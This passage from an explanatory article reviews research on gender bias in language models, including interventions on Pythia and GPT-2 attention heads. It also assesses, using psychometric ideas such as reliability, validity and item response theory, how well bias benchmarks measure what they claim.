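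The 2022 study could only correlate the training text with the bias, whereas Biderman and colleagues changed the text. They repeated the last 7% of training from a checkpoint, using the same data in the same order, but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for four model sizes, and for one of them they also repeated the last 21%. Stereotyped answers on WinoBias became less frequent in every case, and the bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell, most clearly in the larger models.

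This is stronger evidence of a cause than the projection experiment, because only the pronouns differed. However, it tests whether the training text affects the model's behaviour, not whether the embeddings carry that effect. The largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites rather than becoming neutral, which is unsurprising after training on 21 billion tokens that rarely included the word "he".

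### Finding and retraining parts of GPT-2

Input embeddings make up a smaller share of larger models, and Van der Wal accepts that a full analysis has to include the other layers. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), including Zuidema and Van der Wal, examined other layers in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*. They studied the smallest version of GPT-2, an English transformer with 144 attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones.

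For causal mediation analysis, one of their three methods, the group ran the model on a sentence opening such as "The nurse said that", and again with "man" in place of "nurse". They then repeated the first run with one head's output copied from the second. The more this raised the probability of "he" relative to "she", the more that head contributed to the bias. The other methods were an automated search for connections between components and DiffMask+, the group's own technique, which learns a set of heads that shifts the pronoun while changing other predictions as little as possible. Five heads appeared in the results of all three methods, and most of the selected heads were in the last four of the 12 layers.

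The group then retrained only the selected heads on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns, and compared this with retraining other parts. The thesis gives these averages over five runs. The bias scores are the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype:

| Part retrained | CrowS-Pairs | WinoBias | Professions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 |
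| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 |
| Last four attention layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 |
| Ten heads from causal mediation | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.62 |
| Ten heads from DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 |

Choosing the heads carefully gave a clear benefit only on CrowS-Pairs. The best result there was a fall from 0.58 to 0.55, or about eight sentence pairs if the revised test is roughly as large as the original. On WinoBias, the chosen heads did slightly worse than random ones. Retraining the last four attention layers worked as well as retraining the chosen heads, or better, on the two tests other than CrowS-Pairs, and it harmed perplexity least. Van der Wal considers the selected heads the best compromise overall, but the table supports the weaker claim that it helps to know roughly where to retrain and that the exact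 heads matter less.

De Jong, van der Wal and Zuidema extended the work to Dutch in *Causal Methods for a (Mechanistic) Understanding of Gender Bias* (2024), and the thesis adds a second model. The smaller Dutch model is the English GPT-2 with new word embeddings, and causal mediation identified almost the same attention heads as in the English model. Retraining these heads reduced the stereotype score on a translated professions test from 0.80 to 0.60, but retraining ten random heads reduced it to 0.59. Retraining the chosen heads did less damage to the model, raising perplexity from 74.2 to 106.6, compared with 118.1 for the random heads.

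The evidence for targeting specific heads is stronger in the larger model, which was trained on Dutch from the start. Retraining the chosen heads lowered its score from 0.80 to 0.68, compared with 0.77 for random heads, and perplexity rose only slightly, from 36.6 to 38.4. Retraining all attention layers lowered the score to 0.43, where 0.50 is an even split, so the model then slightly favoured the opposite of the stereotype.

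### How others have received the study

According to the University of Amsterdam's press account of the thesis, the model stored gender information in "increasingly specific places", and this reinforced the bias. Gender information did become more localized in the LSTM, but in BERT and Pythia it remained spread over many units. The evidence doesn't show that this localization reinforced the bias even in the LSTM, whose STS-B bias had levelled off during epoch 1, before the gender unit became dominant. The university's statement that targeted changes seem to work "in specific cases" is fair. Its claim that the adjusted model's quality "largely remained intact" fits the larger Dutch model better than the English one, whose perplexity rose by about 17%.

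Published criticism of *The Birth of Bias* is hard to find, as are attempts to repeat its LSTM experiment. *Pythia* and *PolyPythias* cite it for its work on how training data relates to what models learn, but Van der Wal co-wrote both papers. The closest recent parallel is *Is She Even Relevant? When BERT Ignores Explicit Gender Cues* (2026), which trains a Dutch BERT from scratch and finds gender directions at successive checkpoints. Unlike the Amsterdam work, it also tests whether explicit cues in a sentence can override the model's learned gender associations. As the subtitle indicates, they sometimes do not.

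## What makes a bias measure valid and reliable

The findings about the LSTM are only as good as the two scores they depend on, input embedding bias and STS-B bias. In their 2024 JAIR paper, Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues argue that bias measures need the same standard checks that psychologists use to see whether a test of something like intelligence or self-control works.

### Constructs and their stand-ins

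In psychometrics, a construct is a property that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence, and an operationalization is an observable stand-in for it, such as an IQ test. A model's bias is also a construct, and CrowS-Pairs, WinoBias and STS-B are imperfect stand-ins for it. Bias in the training text is a different construct with its own stand-ins, such as word counts.

Even a good proxy for bias can misrepresent how much bias a model has. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues imagine a test that asks schoolchildren to calculate 8!, 9! and 10! (8! is 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1). Weak and average pupils would all score zero, so the test could not distinguish between them. A child who gets two answers right is also not twice as good at arithmetic as a child who gets one. Similarly, a model with double the bias score need not be twice as biased, and a benchmark that distinguishes extreme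 from strong bias may not distinguish strong from moderate bias.

### Should researchers measure harm instead?

Some critics, including Blodgett and colleagues, consider "bias" too vague and would rather study stereotypes or harms. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues still want to measure bias inside models to find the causes of harmful behaviour and predict it in new uses, although they add that these predictions need testing too.

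They answer the charge of vagueness by noting that psychologists study intelligence productively without an agreed definition. In their view, researchers need only a rough shared notion of bias, provided that they state their own assumptions. The comparison is weakened by the fact that different intelligence tests tend to rank people similarly, whereas bias measures often disagree, as the JAIR paper reports. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which of two conflicting measures is wrong. Bommasani and Liang take the opposite approach in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*. They first draw on social science to define social bias explicitly, then derive five measures from that definition.

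Measuring harm instead would not avoid the problem, however, because harm is also a construct and its measures need checking too, though Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues think they are easier to check. Their argument about prediction is harder to defend, because internal scores have correlated only weakly with behaviour in applications. For now, an internal score can suggest what to test in a new application, but it cannot replace the test.

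In his thesis, Van der Wal draws on philosophers of technology, who hold that bias arises in use, so the same output can matter in one setting and not in another. But a bias score has to capture a property of the model, so he treats bias as a disposition, a fairly stable property that shows only under certain conditions, much as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. This would explain how a chatbot can pass a benchmark after safety training and still produce stereotypes in response to an unusual prompt. But it also allows a researcher to dismiss any result that shows no bias by saying that the right conditions had not occurred. To make the idea testable, researchers have to state beforehand when the bias should appear.

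The thesis also narrows the definition of bias. In 2022 any departure from equal associations counted, harmful or not. Van der Wal now counts a property as bias only if it appears in, or helps predict, "unfair or discriminatory treatment", so a link between "carpenter" and men is no longer enough by itself. This brings him closer to the critics, because a bias score must now provide evidence about how people are treated.

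### Reliability

Reliability is how free a measure is from random error. A ruler fixed to a wall gives more consistent heights than a tape measure held by hand. With language models, it is often unclear where the error comes from, because a model is itself a kind of instrument that records how people use words. If the score of a rare word varies widely, the bias measure may be unreliable, or the model may never have learned the word properly.

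Inter-rater reliability is how much people agree when they judge the same items independently. It matters for benchmarks such as CrowS-Pairs, which rely on human annotators. Sentence pairs on which annotators disagree unusually strongly are worth rechecking.

Internal consistency is the extent to which the items of one test agree with each other. On WinoBias, for instance, a model that follows the stereotype in one sentence template should tend to do so in the others. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha, which is roughly the average agreement between two halves of a test over all possible ways of halving it. Its standardised form depends on the number of items, *k*, and the average correlation between them, *r*:

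α = *k* · *r* / [1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*]

Two invented cases show why a high alpha can mislead:

| Items | Average correlation | Calculation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 2 / 2.8 | 0.71 |
| 276 | 0.02 | 5.52 / 6.5 | 0.85 |

STS-B has 276 templates, but the correlation of 0.02 is only illustrative. With a correlation that low, the result on one template would hardly help predict the result on another. The long test still gets the higher alpha because random errors cancel out over many items. Its total would be fairly repeatable, but that would not show that the templates measure a single property. Very high agreement isn't ideal either, since 276 copies of one sentence would be perfectly consistent.

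Parallel-form reliability is the agreement between two versions of a test that should be interchangeable. Researchers testing a chatbot with CrowS-Pairs might ask "Which sentence better reflects reality?" or "Which of the provided options is more realistic?" The wording should not affect the bias score, but there is evidence that it does. *BiAxisBias* (2026) isolates such effects by keeping the stereotypes fixed and varying the test conditions.

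Test-retest reliability is the agreement between repeated measurements of the same test-taker. A psychologist can test a person again after a few weeks, but a saved model does not change with time. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as a repetition. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues suggest three possibilities:

- Train the model again with a different random seed. Earlier studies found that gender bias scores were consistent across seeds for static word embeddings, but not for BERT.
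- Train it on a different but comparable text, such as another random portion of the same collection.
- Compare models trained on text from adjacent months, or two late checkpoints of one model, for example after 99% and 100% of training.

The thesis leaves out the comparison between texts and adds one between sampling seeds. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A good measure should give similar scores despite this variation.

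If two training runs get different scores, the measure may be unreliable, or the runs may have learned different biases. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues leave this question to future research. One approach would be to give every run several parallel versions of the test. If the versions agreed within each run but scores still differed between runs, the runs would probably have learned different biases.

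### Validity

A reliable measure can still measure the wrong thing. Benosman (2025), in *Designing Psychometric Measures for LLMs*, gave GPT-4o three tests of racial bias under 500 combinations of personality traits. When Benosman repeated the tests, the new scores correlated almost perfectly with the old ones on two tests and at 0.86 on the third. But scores from different tests correlated at below 0.25, so the tests apparently didn't measure the same thing.

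Construct validity is how well a measure captures the intended construct. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues discuss three forms of it.

A bias measure has convergent validity if it correlates with things it should correlate with, such as other bias measures, harm in applications, or human stereotypes. The inventors of WEAT, for instance, compared its scores with results from the Implicit Association Test, which uses people's responses to word pairings to detect associations they might not admit to. Associations that were strong in people were also strong in the embeddings. But psychologists dispute the validity of the human test, and this weakens the comparison. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues would prefer to give people the same task as the model, such as choosing between "he" and "she", although people may then give the answer they consider socially acceptable.

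In the thesis, Van der Wal adds "intervention validity", a special case of convergent validity. If a measure locates bias in some part of a model, changing that part should reduce biased behaviour.

Divergent validity means that a measure does not correlate with things it should be independent of. For example, the German word for a female nurse, "Krankenschwester", is grammatically feminine, and a measure of stereotypes should not count that as a stereotype. Scores can also correlate because the methods are similar. A WEAT for gender and a WEAT for race may correlate even if the two biases are unrelated. To detect this, researchers can measure several constructs with several methods and check whether scores agree more when they share a construct or when they share a method.

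Content validity means that a test covers all the important parts of a construct and nothing irrelevant. Gender bias might include both stereotypes and a tendency to treat men as the default, and a test of one could miss the other. CrowS-Pairs has the opposite problem, because it combines nine kinds of bias into one score without showing that they belong together. Researchers could check whether they do by testing whether the combined score predicts harm better than the separate scores.

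### Why a weak model can look unbiased

General ability is a particularly troublesome confounder because a weak model can appear unbiased. Suppose a capable model resolves 95% of pronouns correctly on WinoBias when they fit the stereotype and 85% when they do not. The ten-point gap indicates bias. A small model that does not understand the task and guesses between two people would get about 50% in both cases, so its gap would be about zero, like that of a capable model without bias. On CrowS-Pairs, guessing gives a score of about 50, which is the ideal result. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues therefore advise researchers to control for task difficulty or model ability.

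Companies do not always publish enough information for such a check. Van der Wal's example is the documentation, or model card, that Google published in 2024 for two sizes of its Gemma 1.0 model. It includes these scores:

| Benchmark | 2 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 45.82 | 51.33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 62.58 | 92.54 |
| Winogender | 51.25 | 54.17 |

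Google describes its results as "within acceptable thresholds", but Van der Wal objects that it does not explain in the model card what the thresholds are or what the values represent. BBQ consists of questions that invite stereotyped answers, and the correct response to an ambiguous question is that the text does not provide the answer. The larger model's score of 92.54 could be the percentage of correct responses, which would make it much better than the smaller model, or a measure of bias, which would make it much worse.

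The CrowS-Pairs scores are hard to interpret even if Google used the original method. With 1,508 sentence pairs, chance alone can move a score about 2.5 points either way. The larger model's 51.33 is therefore compatible with no preference, but we could not tell why it had none from the score alone. The smaller model's 45.82 would mean that it slightly favoured the less stereotyped sentences, which also departs from the ideal of 50.

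Even a clearly labelled BBQ score may not measure bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared how 53 models ranked on 56 benchmarks. Rankings by BBQ accuracy were more similar to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. This failure of divergent validity matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

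### The 2022 measures under the same checks

A table in Van der Wal's thesis lists the checks he considers relevant to each study. For the LSTM study, these are test-retest reliability, convergent validity and intervention validity. The list does not include divergent or content validity, where the study has its most obvious gaps.

The claim of test-retest reliability is based on the three training runs, which are only a start. The late checkpoints add some support, since the average input embedding bias had levelled off by then. Scores for individual occupations may still have been changing, however, because increases for some words can offset decreases for others in the average.

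The main evidence for convergent validity is the correlation of 0.48 between the embedding scores and the sentence scores. Its margin of error is wide, and random error in the measures lowers correlations. A correlation of 0.48 would correspond to about 0.69 between error-free scores if both measures had a reliability of 0.7 (0.48 / 0.7), but to only 0.51 if both had a reliability of 0.95. Without reliability figures for the two measures, it is hard to know how closely the properties they measure are related.

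The correlation might also be too high, because both measures use the words "man" and "woman" and depend on the same embedding table.

The correlation of 0.4 to 0.5 with US labour statistics is further evidence of convergent validity. But according to the JAIR paper, such statistics are an imperfect guide to stereotypes, since people may think of an occupation as male even if most of its workers are women.

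Intervention validity rests on the removal experiment, which is weak evidence because it altered "man" and "woman" along with the occupations.

The early link between an occupation's frequency and its embedding score is a problem of divergent validity, because how common a word is should not determine how biased it is. The formula may contribute, because doubling every number in an embedding doubles the bias score without changing the embedding's direction. If frequent words develop longer embeddings sooner, they will tend to get larger scores sooner. Dividing each score by the embedding's length would test this explanation.

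This affects how one interprets the early phases of training. When gender bias appears later for "receptionist" than for "nurse", the model may just have taken longer to learn the rarer word. This is the same problem as with weak models, but within a single training run. The study could have checked for this by comparing the growth of gender bias with the growth of an unrelated association for the same words.

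The group dropped "guy" and "gal" because the results improved without them. Removing poor items is normal in psychometrics, but the JAIR paper warns that a measure adjusted to fit one set of models may not work for others. A fair test would apply the shortened list to models that were not used to choose it.

Both measures have limited content validity because they treat gender as binary and cover only its associations with occupations. They miss, for example, associations with character traits or family roles. The results therefore support claims about occupational stereotypes on a male–female scale, but not about gender bias in general.

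Finally, the "downstream" task is some way from practical use, since few people would use an LSTM to judge whether a sentence about a walking nurse resembles one about a walking woman. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge that "downstream" is a relative term. Tests closer to real harm are more relevant, but their results are harder to trace back to the model's internal bias.

Another study in the thesis tested ten language models in a setting closer to real use. Medical students wrote 51 fictional patient notes, each with a second version that identified the patient as Black or African American. Clinical experts then assessed the models' answers to questions about the notes. Stereotyping often occurred together with factual or reasoning errors, so even in a realistic setting, it can be difficult to separate bias from lack of ability.

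### Limits and reception

Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Psychologists can easily test hundreds of people, but there are far fewer language models to test. No bias measure is good enough to serve as a standard for the others. It is also unclear what corresponds to an individual person when testing language models. In the thesis, Van der Wal suggests that one model with different background instructions might count as several individuals. Benosman's 500 "personalities", for example, could count as 500 test-takers or as one chatbot playing 500 roles.

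Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach had already brought psychometrics to AI in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), which introduced constructs, reliability and validity to research on fair algorithms. Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues call that paper perhaps the closest to their own. They extended its approach to bias in language models and gave more of the psychological background.

The clearest continuation of the JAIR paper comes from the same group. Bachmann, van der Wal and colleagues (2024), in *fl-IRT-ing with Psychometrics to Improve NLP Bias Measurement*, recommend item response theory, which the JAIR paper had mentioned only in a footnote. This theory estimates the properties of test items and test-takers together. In its simplest form, the probability that a model gives a biased response to an item is

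*P* = 1 / [1 + *e*^−(θ − *b*)]

where θ is the model's level of bias and *b* is the level at which the item draws a biased response half the time. With *b* = 2, a model at θ = 0 would give a biased response in 12% of cases and a model at θ = 2 in 50%. Like the factorials, an item with a high *b* is of little use for comparing models with slight bias. Bachmann and colleagues propose using such estimates to find and replace poor items, and to check whether a benchmark can detect subtle as well as severe bias.

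The shortage of test-takers has since eased. The online post *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes a study that applied the theory to 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. In the study, 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance. But models from the same family often resemble each other, so 192 models provide less information than 192 unrelated test-takers would. Desai and colleagues allow for this by treating model families as groups when they estimate uncertainty.

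Outside the Amsterdam group, papers that reach similar conclusions are easier to find than papers that build on this framework or dispute it. Benosman also argues that researchers must recheck psychological tests before using them on chatbots, but does not cite the JAIR paper. Desai and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, used a method from the psychometric literature of the 1950s and found that safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often ranked models differently. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that definitions were often missing or contested and statistical tests were rare. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls for applying the formal models of measurement theory to tests of ability as well.

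Van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues recommend psychology's methods for checking tests, but they do not assume that its questionnaires will work on models. One of those methods is to compare scores with behaviour. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) did this with tests of sexism, racism and morality that psychologists had designed for people. The models' scores correlated with each other as expected, so the tests would have looked sound without this check, but the scores did not reflect how the models behaved in practical tasks such as writing reference letters.
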